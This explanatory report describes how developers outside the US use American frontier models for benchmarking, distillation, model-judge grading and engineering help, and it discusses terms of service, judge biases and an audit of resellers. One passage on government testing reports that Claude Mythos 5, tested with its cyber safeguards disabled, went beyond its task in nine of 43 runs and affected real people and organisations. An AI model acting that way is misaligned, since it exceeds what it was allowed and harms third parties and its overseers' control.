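# How Other Countries Use American Frontier AI Models to Build Their Own

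## Background: what a foreign developer can get from an American model

Companies, universities and governments outside the United States use American AI models to help build their own. Three companies make most of these American models: OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Their best systems are frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A foreign developer can compare its own model with a frontier model, train its model on the frontier model's answers, use the frontier model to grade its model's work, or use it to help with the engineering. The American companies allow some of these uses but forbid many of them. The US and Chinese governments have argued over the issue since February 2026, when Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, accused three Chinese companies of copying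 Claude's abilities on an industrial scale.

### How developers make a language model

A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to predict what comes next in a text. Developers set these weights by training the model in stages.

In pre-training, the developer runs the model over trillions of words from web pages, books and computer code. At each point the model produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training software adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more likely. After enough training, the model has learned grammar, many facts and some ability to reason. It is still awkward to use because it only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

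In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on example requests paired with good answers, so that it learns to answer requests rather than ramble. The next step is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, each attempt receives a score called the reward signal, and the software adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. A few lines of code can score the answer to a maths problem with a known solution, but scoring a business letter or a legal memo takes judgement. Developers often give that job to a model judge, a model that scores or compares the answers of other models.

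Pre-training has traditionally taken nearly all the computing power. The Chinese company DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model (December 2024) put the full training run at 2.788 million hours of chip time, of which pre-training took 2.664 million and supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together took about 5,000. Reinforcement learning has since taken a much larger share, as developers have moved to longer tasks with many attempts at each. Besides chips, the later stages need expert answers, tasks hard enough to be worth attempting, and a grader that the model cannot easily exploit. People who can supply these are slow and expensive. A frontier model supplies them on request, which is the main reason a foreign developer would want one.

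### Weights and answers

Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model on their own machines, retrain it, remove its safety training and pass it on, and the original developer cannot switch it off. Some companies, including DeepSeek, publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Models released this way are called open-weight models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control and sell access through an API, a paid interface that lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive answers. One request and its answer make up an exchange, the unit providers use to count suspected copying. An API customer cannot inspect the model's internals or alter it, and the provider can log the customer's traffic, slow it down or close the account.

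The provider cannot take the answers back, though. A customer who has saved the text of an answer can train on it as many times as it likes, long after losing the account. In a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a former engineer at Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, said this appeals to teams short of computing power because they can reuse the answer to one expensive query.

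On paper, the customer even owns the model's answers. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement assigns all rights in the output to the customer. Anthropic does much the same, and Google promises not to claim ownership. This is compatible with the restrictions described below, because a customer can own the text and still agree not to use it in a particular way.

Buying an American model's answers gives a developer much less than having the model itself. The answers usually come without the full reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer, because most American providers now hide or summarise that text. The developer also needs a decent pre-trained model to train on the answers, and the chips to train it.

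### Four uses

The simplest use is comparison. Suppose a laboratory in Seoul wants to know how well its new model repairs software. It gives the same 500 bug reports to its own model and to GPT, and compares how many each one fixes. An ordinary account is enough for this, because the test takes only 500 tasks, or a few thousand if the laboratory repeats it to average out luck.

Developers can also use a frontier model's answers as training examples. The Reuters investigation described a November 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model. They assembled 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which Alibaba had pre-trained on about 18 trillion tokens. At 5,000 tokens each, the examples would total about 54 million tokens,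 less than 1/300,000 of the pre-training data. A small collection can therefore be enough to teach a narrow skill, but broad improvement in coding or in using software tools requires far more. The Chinese companies that Anthropic accused had together collected over 16 million exchanges, by Anthropic's count.

A developer can use the American model as a grader and may keep only the scores it produces. Suppose a company is training its model to write Korean business letters. The model drafts sixteen letters for each prompt, and Claude scores every draft against a rubric that awards points for the right level of politeness and for answering the customer's actual complaint. Those scores are the reward signal. With 10,000 prompts, one pass takes 160,000 gradings, and training may involve several passes. Grading can therefore use up requests to the American model faster than anything else on this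 list, unless the company collects one set of scores and trains its own grader on them.

The last and most ordinary use is help with engineering. An engineer whose training run crashed can paste the error log into Claude and ask what went wrong, or have Claude write the code that spreads the work over a thousand chips. The number of requests depends on how many engineers there are and how much they delegate, and a coding agent may send hundreds to finish one job. Because the traffic looks like that of any other software firm, and none of it has to end up in the new model's training data, Claude's contribution is hard to measure from outside.

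### From compression to dispute

Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, then all at Google, named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), where they used it to compress large models, or groups of models, into small ones that were cheaper to run. Teacher and student had the same owner, so nobody had grounds to object. That changed in March 2023, when a Stanford group released Alpaca, a small Meta model that the group had fine-tuned for less than $600 on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. Many others followed, but researchers at Berkeley soon found that such models had picked up the teacher's confident style and much less of its knowledge, which made cheap imitation seem unpromising. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came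 close to OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen evidence of distillation, without giving details. DeepSeek later denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs, but acknowledged that the web pages in its pre-training data included text from OpenAI's models.

### Distillation, breach of contract and theft

"They distilled it", "they broke the rules" and "they stole it" are separate charges, and any one of them can be true without the others. Much of the argument over R1 treated them as a single charge.

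Distillation is the technical term for training a student model on a teacher model's outputs. Anthropic describes the method as "widely used and legitimate" and notes that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. The Shanghai project was distillation, but testing a model against GPT or asking Claude to fix a crash is not. Using a model to grade a student's answers is harder to classify, because the judge's text never enters the student's training examples but its scores shape the student through the reward signal. Anthropic listed this kind of grading among its complaints.

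Each provider's contract determines which uses of its models are allowed. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that lets anyone train on its outputs, so a company that distils R1 does not breach DeepSeek's terms. By contrast, a programmer in Shanghai might buy access to Claude from a reseller, an intermediary that sells access to a model, often without permission. Using that access to repair a payroll program would break Anthropic's rules even though it involves no distillation. Unauthorised distillation means distilling a model in breach of its provider's terms or access rules. American officials tend to call this "adversarial" or "malicious" distillation, and Anthropic calls it "illicit".

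Legality is the least clear of the three. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne states flatly that distillation is not illegal. American officials do not directly dispute this, but at meetings in Chengdu in July 2026 they told Chinese regulators that some collecting of model output could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice and said it was open to acting against real theft. How a developer gained access to a model may matter more than what it did with the answers, since opening accounts under false names can be fraud whatever the purpose. Some of this activity could also be illegal under export-control law, which governments use to license or forbid the supply of technology to foreigners.

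A weak point in the property argument is that the providers sign the output over to their customers. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, however, transfers the rights "subject to Customer's compliance", so a customer that trains a rival model may never have owned the output. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement attached no such condition to its transfer.

The contracts also limit how much money the providers can recover. Anthropic's standard terms exclude lost profits and, as far as the law permits, cap what either side can owe the other at the fees paid over the previous twelve months. A customer that spent $50,000 on Claude in that period and built a competitor would apparently owe Anthropic at most $50,000 for the breach. OpenAI can seek more in some cases because its cap doesn't apply to wilful misconduct. Either company can ask a court to order the customer to stop, but the practical remedy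 against a developer in another country is to close its account.

### What the terms forbid

All three companies prohibit customers from building competitors. Under OpenAI's *Business terms*, a customer may not use output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services. The May 2025 agreement gives two exceptions. A customer may train models that sort or classify data, provided it keeps them to itself, and it may customise OpenAI's models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. A Korean retailer could use GPT's answers to train an internal model that sorts complaints, but not to train a chatbot for sale.

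Anthropic forbids customers to use its services "to build a competing product or service", including to train competing models, without its express approval. This is broader than OpenAI's wording because it also covers competing products that are not models. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 23 March, prohibit developing models that compete with Google's services. They also prohibit attempts to extract or replicate Google's own models.

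The bans predate the present dispute. OpenAI's terms of March 2023 already included one (OpenAI, 2023). Google's ban was once much broader. Its *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) prohibited customers from using the services to develop machine learning models of any kind.

Read literally, all three bans cover using a model to help engineer or grade a rival, as well as to collect training examples. It is less clear whether they cover using it as a benchmark. Publishing a comparison doesn't build a model, but a laboratory that tests against Claude every week and uses the results to decide what to train next is arguably using Claude to build a competitor. None of the three companies defines "compete", so although a national general-purpose chatbot surely competes with their models, one that reads Finnish medical notes might not.

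### Where the companies do not sell

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each publish a list of the places they serve, and places missing from a company's list are generally off limits. The lists from the first half of 2026 all omit China, Hong Kong, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Cuba. OpenAI also omits Venezuela. Google serves Venezuela but omits Afghanistan and Myanmar, though it invites developers in unlisted places to try Gemini through its cloud platform, Vertex AI, so Gemini may still be available in some of them. The list in Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* is the shortest. It also omits Venezuela, Afghanistan, Myanmar, Yemen, Libya, Nicaragua, Ethiopia, Eritrea, Mali, Sudan, South Sudan, Somalia, the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

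Anthropic also looks at who owns the customer. In September 2025, it barred any business more than 50% owned by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever the business operates, and gave distillation as one reason (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), Anthropic's usage policy, in force from 12 November 2026, also covers businesses that people or organisations in such a region control by other means. OpenAI's geographical clause concerns where the customer and its users are, and a separate rule bars anyone on a US government restricted-party list. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore is in a country that OpenAI serves, while Anthropic turns it away because of its parent.

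## American models as a yardstick for foreign ones

A developer can learn how good the best American models are without an account with an American company, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish test scores with their releases and independent testers publish more. With an account, the developer can also run the American models on its own tasks, in its own language or industry.

The choice of tasks can change which model ranks first. *EHR-Bench* (2026) is a Chinese benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) for recruitment software, with six families of tasks such as extraction, classification and retrieval. When each family is left out in turn, Claude Opus 5 has the highest average in four of the six cases. The Chinese model Kimi K3 comes first without the retrieval tasks, and another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, comes first without the ranking tasks. A general leaderboard would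 not show a recruitment firm how the ranking changes with these tasks.

Direct access also shows which tasks a developer's model fails. If GPT fixes 350 of the Seoul laboratory's 500 bug reports and the laboratory's own model fixes 300, a published score would show only the gap of 50. With both sets of answers, the laboratory might find that both models fixed 260 reports, GPT alone fixed 90, its own model alone fixed 40, and neither fixed 110. The 90 that only GPT fixed are the useful ones, because they show what a current model can do that the laboratory's cannot. If 50 of those involve database code, the laboratory can work on that weakness and set a target for the next version, such as halving that number. The 110 that neither model fixed may be too hard, or the tests may be faulty.

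### How DeepSeek compared its model with American ones

The main table in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek's V4 models, compares six models on 22 benchmarks. Three are American (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and three are Chinese (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1). DeepSeek ran its own model on the coding tasks in an in-house framework with a command line, a file editor and a limit of 500 steps. For two tests on very long documents, it also ran Claude and Gemini itself to keep the configuration the same for all the models. It left GPT-5.4 out of these tests because OpenAI's API failed to respond to many of its queries. DeepSeek evidently had working access to Claude and Gemini, although neither Anthropic nor Google lists China among the places it serves.

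Some rows of the table are much more useful than others. On SWE-Verified, a test of repairing real software, Claude, Gemini, Kimi and DeepSeek all scored between 80.2% and 80.8%, so the test hardly separates them any more. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of short factual questions, Gemini scored 75.6% and DeepSeek 57.9%. That gives DeepSeek a clear target, and it could have learned from a public leaderboard that Gemini was strong on facts.

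Access mattered more for the private tests. DeepSeek collected about 200 programming tasks from more than 50 of its engineers and kept 30. Its model passed 67% of them, against 47% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 70% for Claude Opus 4.5. The gap with Opus 4.5 is a single task, so the test can only show that the two models are roughly level. In the caption, DeepSeek describes the outside models as "included strictly for evaluation purposes", presumably because of the distillation dispute.

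DeepSeek also wrote 30 office tasks in Chinese, from 13 industries, and had people compare its model's answers with those of Claude Opus 4.6 without knowing which model wrote which. DeepSeek's model won or tied 63% of the time. The reviewers found that the model sometimes missed formatting instructions, was worse at condensing long texts, and made unattractive slides. In everyday Chinese writing it beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 62.7% to 34.1%, but on the hardest writing prompts it lost narrowly to Claude Opus 4.5. Developers can act on such findings, which public leaderboards would not have provided.

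Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, also measures its models against American ones. *GLM-5* (2026) has a table with Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, and introduces a private suite of programming tasks called CC-Bench-V2.

### How a model judge works

Developers leave much of this comparing to a model judge instead of people. The usual procedure is simple:

1. The developer sends the same request to both models and collects the two answers.
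2. It gives the judge the request, the answers labelled A and B, and a rubric, which is a list of what counts as good.
3. The judge writes a short explanation and ends with a verdict, A or B.
4. The developer repeats this over hundreds of requests and counts each model's wins.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested models as judges with a rubric of six criteria, including helpfulness and accuracy. They paid between $0.31 and $7.28 per 1,000 judgments for five 2026 models, of which Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the most expensive. At those prices, comparing two models on 500 requests and judging each pair of answers twice costs less than $10 in judging fees.

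To put many models on one scale, testers turn win rates into ratings like those of chess players. If one model wins a share p of its comparisons with another, the gap between their ratings is

400 × log10(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose the Seoul laboratory's new model beats its old one in 320 of 500 comparisons, or 64%. Dividing 0.64 by 0.36 gives 1.78. The base-10 logarithm of 1.78 is 0.25, and multiplying that by 400 gives the new model a lead of 100 rating points. A win rate of 50% gives a gap of zero. The formula can also convert a rating gap into a win rate. On GDPval-AA, a rating of office work in DeepSeek's table, GPT-5.4 led DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 120 points, which corresponds to winning about two in three comparisons.

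The rating is approximate. With 500 comparisons, chance alone gives the 64% a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, so the true gap could be from about 69 to 133 points. This range doesn't account for mistakes by the judge.

### Where judges go wrong

The best-known mistake models make as judges is favouring an answer because of its position in the prompt. Lukassen and colleagues tested this by swapping the two answers in each of 439 pairs. Two older OpenAI models changed their verdicts in 37% and 21% of cases, on top of the changes that came from simply asking again. None of the five models from 2026 exceeded 6%.

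These rates can greatly affect a model's rating. Suppose two models are equally good, but the developer of one always puts its own first, and the judge's order-dependent verdicts all go to the first answer. If 37 in 100 verdicts depend on order, the developer's model would win 68.5% of the time and appear 135 points better. If 6 in 100 do, the false lead shrinks to about 21 points. Asking in both orders and averaging the results removes the false lead but doubles the cost.

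Length bias is harder to correct because its direction varies between judges. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the models tested preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better of two answers, all five of the 2026 judges marked it down too often, whereas the older GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding. If a developer changes judges between versions of its model, that alone may therefore change the model's rating. Emotional wording swayed the newer judges as much as the older ones.

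Researchers disagree about whether judges also favour their own writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names made almost no difference, so the judges were probably responding to style or to the kind of evidence they prefer. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found the preference even when judges worked through a list of criteria. On both a medical and a coding test, the preference grew with the length of the answer.

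A strong model may rate its own answers highly because they are good rather than because it is biased. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), seven of ten judges scored their own selections above those of others. The preference disappeared once the analysis controlled for quality and excluded two judges that could barely tell good work from bad. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adds that questions hard enough for a model to get wrong are also hard for it to grade. The paper proposes comparing how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a wrong answer from an equally able model, and counting only the excess as bias.

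This objection applies less to the medical study, because it compared how different judges ranked the same answer. Some self-preference is probably real, but its size depends heavily on the task and the method, and nobody has a ready-made correction for developers to apply. The practical risk is greatest when Claude or GPT is both the judge and one of the models being judged. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews earlier research suggesting that judges also favour models that behave like them. If so, a foreign model trained on Claude's answers could get an inflated score from Claude. Using judges from several companies and having people check a sample would expose much of this bias.

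### Unofficial APIs and the wrong model

A developer in a country that the American companies do not serve may buy access from a reseller, but cannot be sure which model answered. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, March 2026) is the first systematic audit of such services. The researchers began with papers with public code from two 2024 research conferences. Among 92 projects that used language-model APIs, 21 had used at least one unofficial service. The researchers then searched for those services' addresses in other public code, which led them to 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed.

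They then tested three popular services in depth. Each offered the same eight models (three from OpenAI, three from Google and two from DeepSeek), which made 24 combinations of service and model. They put the same questions to all 24 and to the official APIs. They also sent prompts designed to identify a model by how it answers, and matched the replies against a database of known models. This fingerprinting was right 96% of the time in trials where the team knew the true model.

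Of the 24 combinations, 11 (45.83%) failed the identity check, and three more gave answers unusually far from the official ones. Seven of the 11 failures involved American models, and four involved DeepSeek's. Four of the seven American failures matched a newer or larger American model than the one advertised, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of 2.0 Flash. Only the other three matched small Chinese models. GPT-5 at two services resembled GLM-4-9B, and GPT-4o-mini at the third resembled Qwen2.5-7B. The GPT-5 matches are in some doubt, because the supposed GPT-5 lost only 2 to 8 percentage points on a hard mathematics test, and such a small model would be expected to lose much more.

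A model that passed the identity check could still perform poorly. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three services, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% there, compared with 83.82% through Google's API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services had disabled or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. The loss of accuracy had no measurable relation to the price charged.

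This is worse than having no yardstick, because a developer whose own medical model scored 60% would think it had beaten Gemini by 23 points when it was really 24 points behind. The audit means that neither the researchers behind the 187 papers nor their readers can be certain which model produced the results. It does not show that the results are wrong, because it tested only three of the 17 services and did not rerun any of the papers' experiments. Zhang and colleagues estimate that repeating one paper's experiments would take $50 to $500 in API fees and about 40 hours of work. If researchers have no official access, they advise them to record the address and date, and to keep checking the model's identity throughout the experiment.

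### Governments as testers

Governments test American models too, usually to learn how they could be misused. Britain's AI Security Institute, part of its science and technology ministry, works directly with the companies and has typically received models before their release. It can also get deeper access than customers do. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking abilities with the usual cyber safeguards disabled. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond its task and affected real people and organisations. The institute then paused its most dangerous cyber tests. On 1 October, it wrote in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing.

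This access depends on the goodwill of the companies and of Washington. In early September 2026, Anthropic for the first time released a model without sending it to the institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British until American officials had reviewed them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on 22 September. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the White House wanted to secure American systems first. The administration had reversed its position by 11 October, according to a newspaper account carried by The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing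 of AI models* (2026).

If early access ended for good, the institute could still buy the public version after release, as any ministry can in a country the companies serve. But that version has safeguards, and when a model refuses to write an attack program, the institute learns little about whether it could write one. The institute could still fully test open-weight models, and it has already found that two Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, match the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. It could keep updating the Chinese side of that comparison, but its results for American models would become outdated.

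### What a developer loses when access ends

A developer that lost all access to American models would still know roughly where the frontier is, because independent testers would keep running the newest ones and publishing the results. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ran Kimi K3 through its full set of tests for $2,437, and figures in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) imply about $3,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,600 for Claude Fable 5. Many organisations outside China can afford to do the same at those prices. Chinese testers are in a weaker position, because someone must have access to the American models to keep their rankings up to date. *OpenCompass* (2026), which describes an evaluation platform from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, lists Gemini 3 Pro at 81.3, GLM-5 at 79.0 and GPT-5 at 78.8 on an average of six benchmarks.

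Some measurements do not require American models. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek compared its base models by how well they predicted private documents and code that it had kept out of training. The measure, bits per byte, is the amount of information needed to correct a model's predictions, so a lower number is better. It shows whether the new version improves on the last one, but not how either compares with Claude.

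Without GPT, the Seoul laboratory would mainly lose the list of 90 bug reports that GPT could fix and its own model could not. It would still see its model's 200 failures, but it would not know which of them a better model could avoid. It could recover much of the list with a strong open-weight model, but it would miss the bugs that only the newest American models can fix. It might also ask a partner abroad to run the test, if it were willing to share its private tasks. These substitutes are least satisfactory for a laboratory close to the frontier, because the failures it most wants to find are on tasks that no open-weight model can yet do.

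## Training foreign models on American models' answers

Besides comparing answers, the Seoul laboratory could train its model on GPT's fixes. It would need fixes for new bugs like the 90 that only GPT repaired, because a model trained on the test cases themselves might pass them next time without improving at anything else. An API customer usually cannot use the original method of distillation, which required more than the text a teacher model produces.

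### Matching the teacher's probabilities

In the method that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, not just the token the teacher would pick. A standard measure of the mismatch at each position is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(T ‖ S) = Σ T(v) × log(T(v) / S(v))

T(v) is the probability the teacher gives to token v, S(v) is the probability the student gives it, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two models give every token the same probability. The training software adds up the divergence at every position in a text and adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total.

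Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher assigns probabilities of 90% to Canberra, 8% to Sydney and 2% to Melbourne, while the student assigns 50%, 40% and 10%. With natural logarithms, the three terms are 0.529, −0.129 and −0.032, so the divergence is about 0.37. Training raises the student's probability for Canberra and lowers the other two until all three match the teacher's.

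Copying the small probabilities is useful because they show how the teacher generalises. In an example from Hinton and his colleagues, a good model shown a picture of a BMW may assign a small probability to "garbage truck" and a much smaller one to "carrot". A student trained on both probabilities learns something about what cars look like that it would not learn from the label "BMW" alone.

### Learning from text alone

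An API customer normally gets the teacher's text without the probabilities behind it. The training software can then only make the student more likely to write the same text. It minimises

L = −Σ log S(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where x is the request and yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's answer. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with a model in place of the human author. If the teacher writes "Canberra", the student's loss on that word is −log 0.5, or 0.69, and training pushes the student towards Canberra. The developer never learns that the teacher thought Sydney four times as likely as Melbourne.

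Both methods nevertheless aim at the same result. Averaged over all the answers the teacher might write, the loss on text equals

KL(T ‖ S) + H(T),

where the divergence now covers whole answers and H(T), the entropy, measures how much the teacher's answers vary. Training the student cannot change H(T), so reducing the average loss reduces the divergence. With unlimited samples, the student would end up matching the teacher's probabilities after all.

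The customer gets less information from each token. The developer would have to ask the question about 180 times to estimate Sydney's 8% to within about two percentage points. Repeating the question is hopeless for long answers, because two samples usually diverge after a few words, and most of the later positions occur in the data only once.

A practical advantage of text is that any language model can train on it. Matching probabilities token by token requires both models to split text into the same tokens, and models from different companies usually don't.

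### Keeping only the correct answers

The teacher's text includes its mistakes. For a maths problem with a known solution, the developer can request several answers, discard those with the wrong result and train on the rest, a procedure called rejection sampling. The student then learns from a modified version of the teacher's distribution:

q(y | x) = T(y | x) × r(x, y) / Z(x)

Here r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and Z is the share of the teacher's attempts that are correct.

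Training only on correct answers makes up for much of the information lost when a developer can see the teacher's text but not its full probabilities. Most of the missing probabilities concern wording or errors, while the developer mainly wants to know which solutions work. Filtered text can even be better for this purpose. If the teacher answers "Sydney" 8% of the time when asked for Australia's capital, a student that matched it perfectly would do the same, but training only on correct answers wouldn't teach the student that mistake.

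Filtering for correct answers takes more attempts on hard problems. If the teacher solves a problem in 70% of attempts, four attempts will produce at least one correct answer more than 99% of the time. At a success rate of 5%, the developer needs about 45 attempts for a 90% chance of getting a correct answer. The filtered data therefore tends to contain too many easy problems. An answer can also pass the filter by reaching the right number through faulty reasoning. When there is no known answer to check against, a person or a model has to judge the answers.

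### The Shanghai experiments

In *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) give a fairly detailed account of the Shanghai Jiao Tong University project. They ran two experiments. One, on mathematics, used tens of thousands of examples. The other used 10,750 bilingual examples to test what else the training changed.

For the mathematics experiment, the team took olympiad-level problems from public collections and its own. It removed problems that relied on pictures, required a proof or had no labelled answer, and kept those with a numerical answer that software could check. It then used GPT-4o mini, a cheap OpenAI model, to make the existing solutions longer and more detailed and put the final answers in a standard format.

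The team chose Qwen2.5-Math-72B, an Alibaba model, as the student because it was already strong in mathematics. They fine-tuned it first on the rewritten solutions, to get it used to long step-by-step answers, and then on solutions distilled from o1. Both rounds therefore included text from OpenAI's models. The paper calls the teacher "O1", which was then a family of models. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a review of attempts to reproduce o1, identifies it as the smaller o1-mini.

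Huang and colleagues tested the student model on 500 problems from an older benchmark and on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Average tokens per AIME answer | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (teacher) | 21 of 30 | 9,903 | 90.0% |
| Student | 13 of 30 | 8,016 | 87.2% |
| o1-preview | 12 of 30 | 9,083 | 85.5% |

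The student's lead over o1-preview, the paper's headline result, was one problem on AIME and 1.7 points on the other test, both small enough to be due to chance. The student solved eight fewer AIME problems than its teacher. The table omits Qwen2.5-Math-72B's scores before the training, so readers can't tell from it how much of the student's ability came from OpenAI's answers. The results do show that a university group could bring an open-weight model to about the level of o1-preview two months after OpenAI announced it.

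### Style, facts and skills

In the second experiment, the team trained a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, on the 10,750 mathematics examples. Three experts then rated its answers to 100 general requests, mostly about long-term planning. The average rating rose from 81.6 to 88 out of 100 on one half of the test and from 77.2 to 87.2 on the other.

The model's factual knowledge did not improve. Its accuracy fell from 10.58% to 10.41% on SimpleQA, from 47.08% to 45.76% on a Chinese equivalent, and from 69.08% to 62.65% on a third set of factual questions. Huang and colleagues attribute the lower scores largely to the model's longer reasoning, during which it sometimes tried to use a search engine it didn't have and made up the results. The model became slightly better at rejecting false assumptions in questions. Its score on one of three safety tests dropped from 92% to 86.5%, while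 its scores on the other two hardly changed.

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023), a Berkeley study, describes models of up to 13 billion weights trained on as many as 150 million tokens of imitation data from ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated the models' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's, but the models improved little or not at all on targeted tests of tasks that the imitation data did not cover well. The study concluded that open-weight developers would gain more from building better base models than from imitating proprietary ones.

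That conclusion needs updating for reasoning. *Scaling of Search and Learning* reports that Open-o1, a public collection of answers with long reasoning, improved two small models' scores on reasoning benchmarks as well as changing their style. One explanation is that a few thousand worked solutions can teach a model to check a result or try another approach when one fails, and that these habits can carry over to new problems. Facts don't carry over in this way, because learning one country's capital does not help a model name another's. Developers can therefore expect distillation to teach methods more readily than knowledge, and should not rely on human ratings alone to judge whether it has worked.

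### From maths answers to plans for software agents

The Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne describes two later projects that used different kinds of output from the teacher model. In one, Alibaba researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the responses before training smaller Qwen models on them. This could help most in languages where good written examples are scarce, though the smaller models would also learn any unnatural phrasing that the scoring missed.

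In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, reported using GPT-4o to write plans for groups of AI agents working on programming problems. They used the plans to help train a smaller model to organise such work. To add a new export format to a program, for example, a plan might have one agent find the relevant code, a second write the function and a third test it. The smaller model needs to learn only how to divide the work, because other models can write the code.

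An older model can still be a useful teacher if it is better than the student at the particular task or cheaper than the alternatives. GPT-4o, a teacher in the Meituan paper, was almost two years old when the paper appeared.

Published papers are a poor guide to how companies train their commercial models. Huang and colleagues complained that undisclosed distillation was widespread, and rated the openness of seven attempts to reproduce OpenAI's o1 out of 100. Their own project got the highest score, 79, while DeepSeek's R1-Lite got 20, Moonshot's k0-math 16 and Skywork's o1 model zero. A low score means that a developer disclosed little, which doesn't prove that it used distillation. Even Huang's Shanghai team withheld some details of its distillation, citing OpenAI's terms of use.

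### Why the reasoning is worth more than the answer

The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999. A student model trained on that number alone is given the correct result but no example of how to reach it. The teacher model's reasoning trace might run to 10,000 tokens, and each one is a training target. The trace may show the teacher trying a method, backtracking when it fails, and checking the result.

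The difference is easier to see in a formula. If z stands for a possible line of reasoning and a for the final answer, the student's probability of giving that answer is

S(a | x) = Σ S(z | x) × S(a | x, z),

summed over every line of reasoning the student might produce. Training on the answer alone raises the total without indicating which z to use, so the student may simply memorise the result. Training on the trace directly raises the probability of a line of reasoning that worked.

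Small improvements at each step add up over a long task. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and the student gets each one right 95% of the time. If it never corrects an error, it solves the problem in 21% of attempts. At 98% per step, it solves it in 55%. Training on a trace can make the student more accurate at each step and teach it to find and repair its mistakes.

Huang and colleagues list three other ways for developers to get such material: people writing down their full thought process, several models debating a problem, and software searching through many possible solution paths. They found distillation cheaper and more reliable. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI companies, calls this kind of reasoning "a prime target".

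A summary leaves out much of what makes a trace useful. Suppose Claude is repairing a program that prints the wrong date. Its summary might mention an error in the handling of time zones. The full trace might show that Claude first ran a query to rule out the database, then found that the error appeared only after midnight in London. A student trained on the summary would get the conclusion without the test that led to it.

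### 80.4% against 71.8%

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, describes how the company protects Claude's reasoning. Anthropic also measured how much that reasoning helps in training another model. According to 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report on the publication, a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with 71.8% when trained on summarised reasoning.

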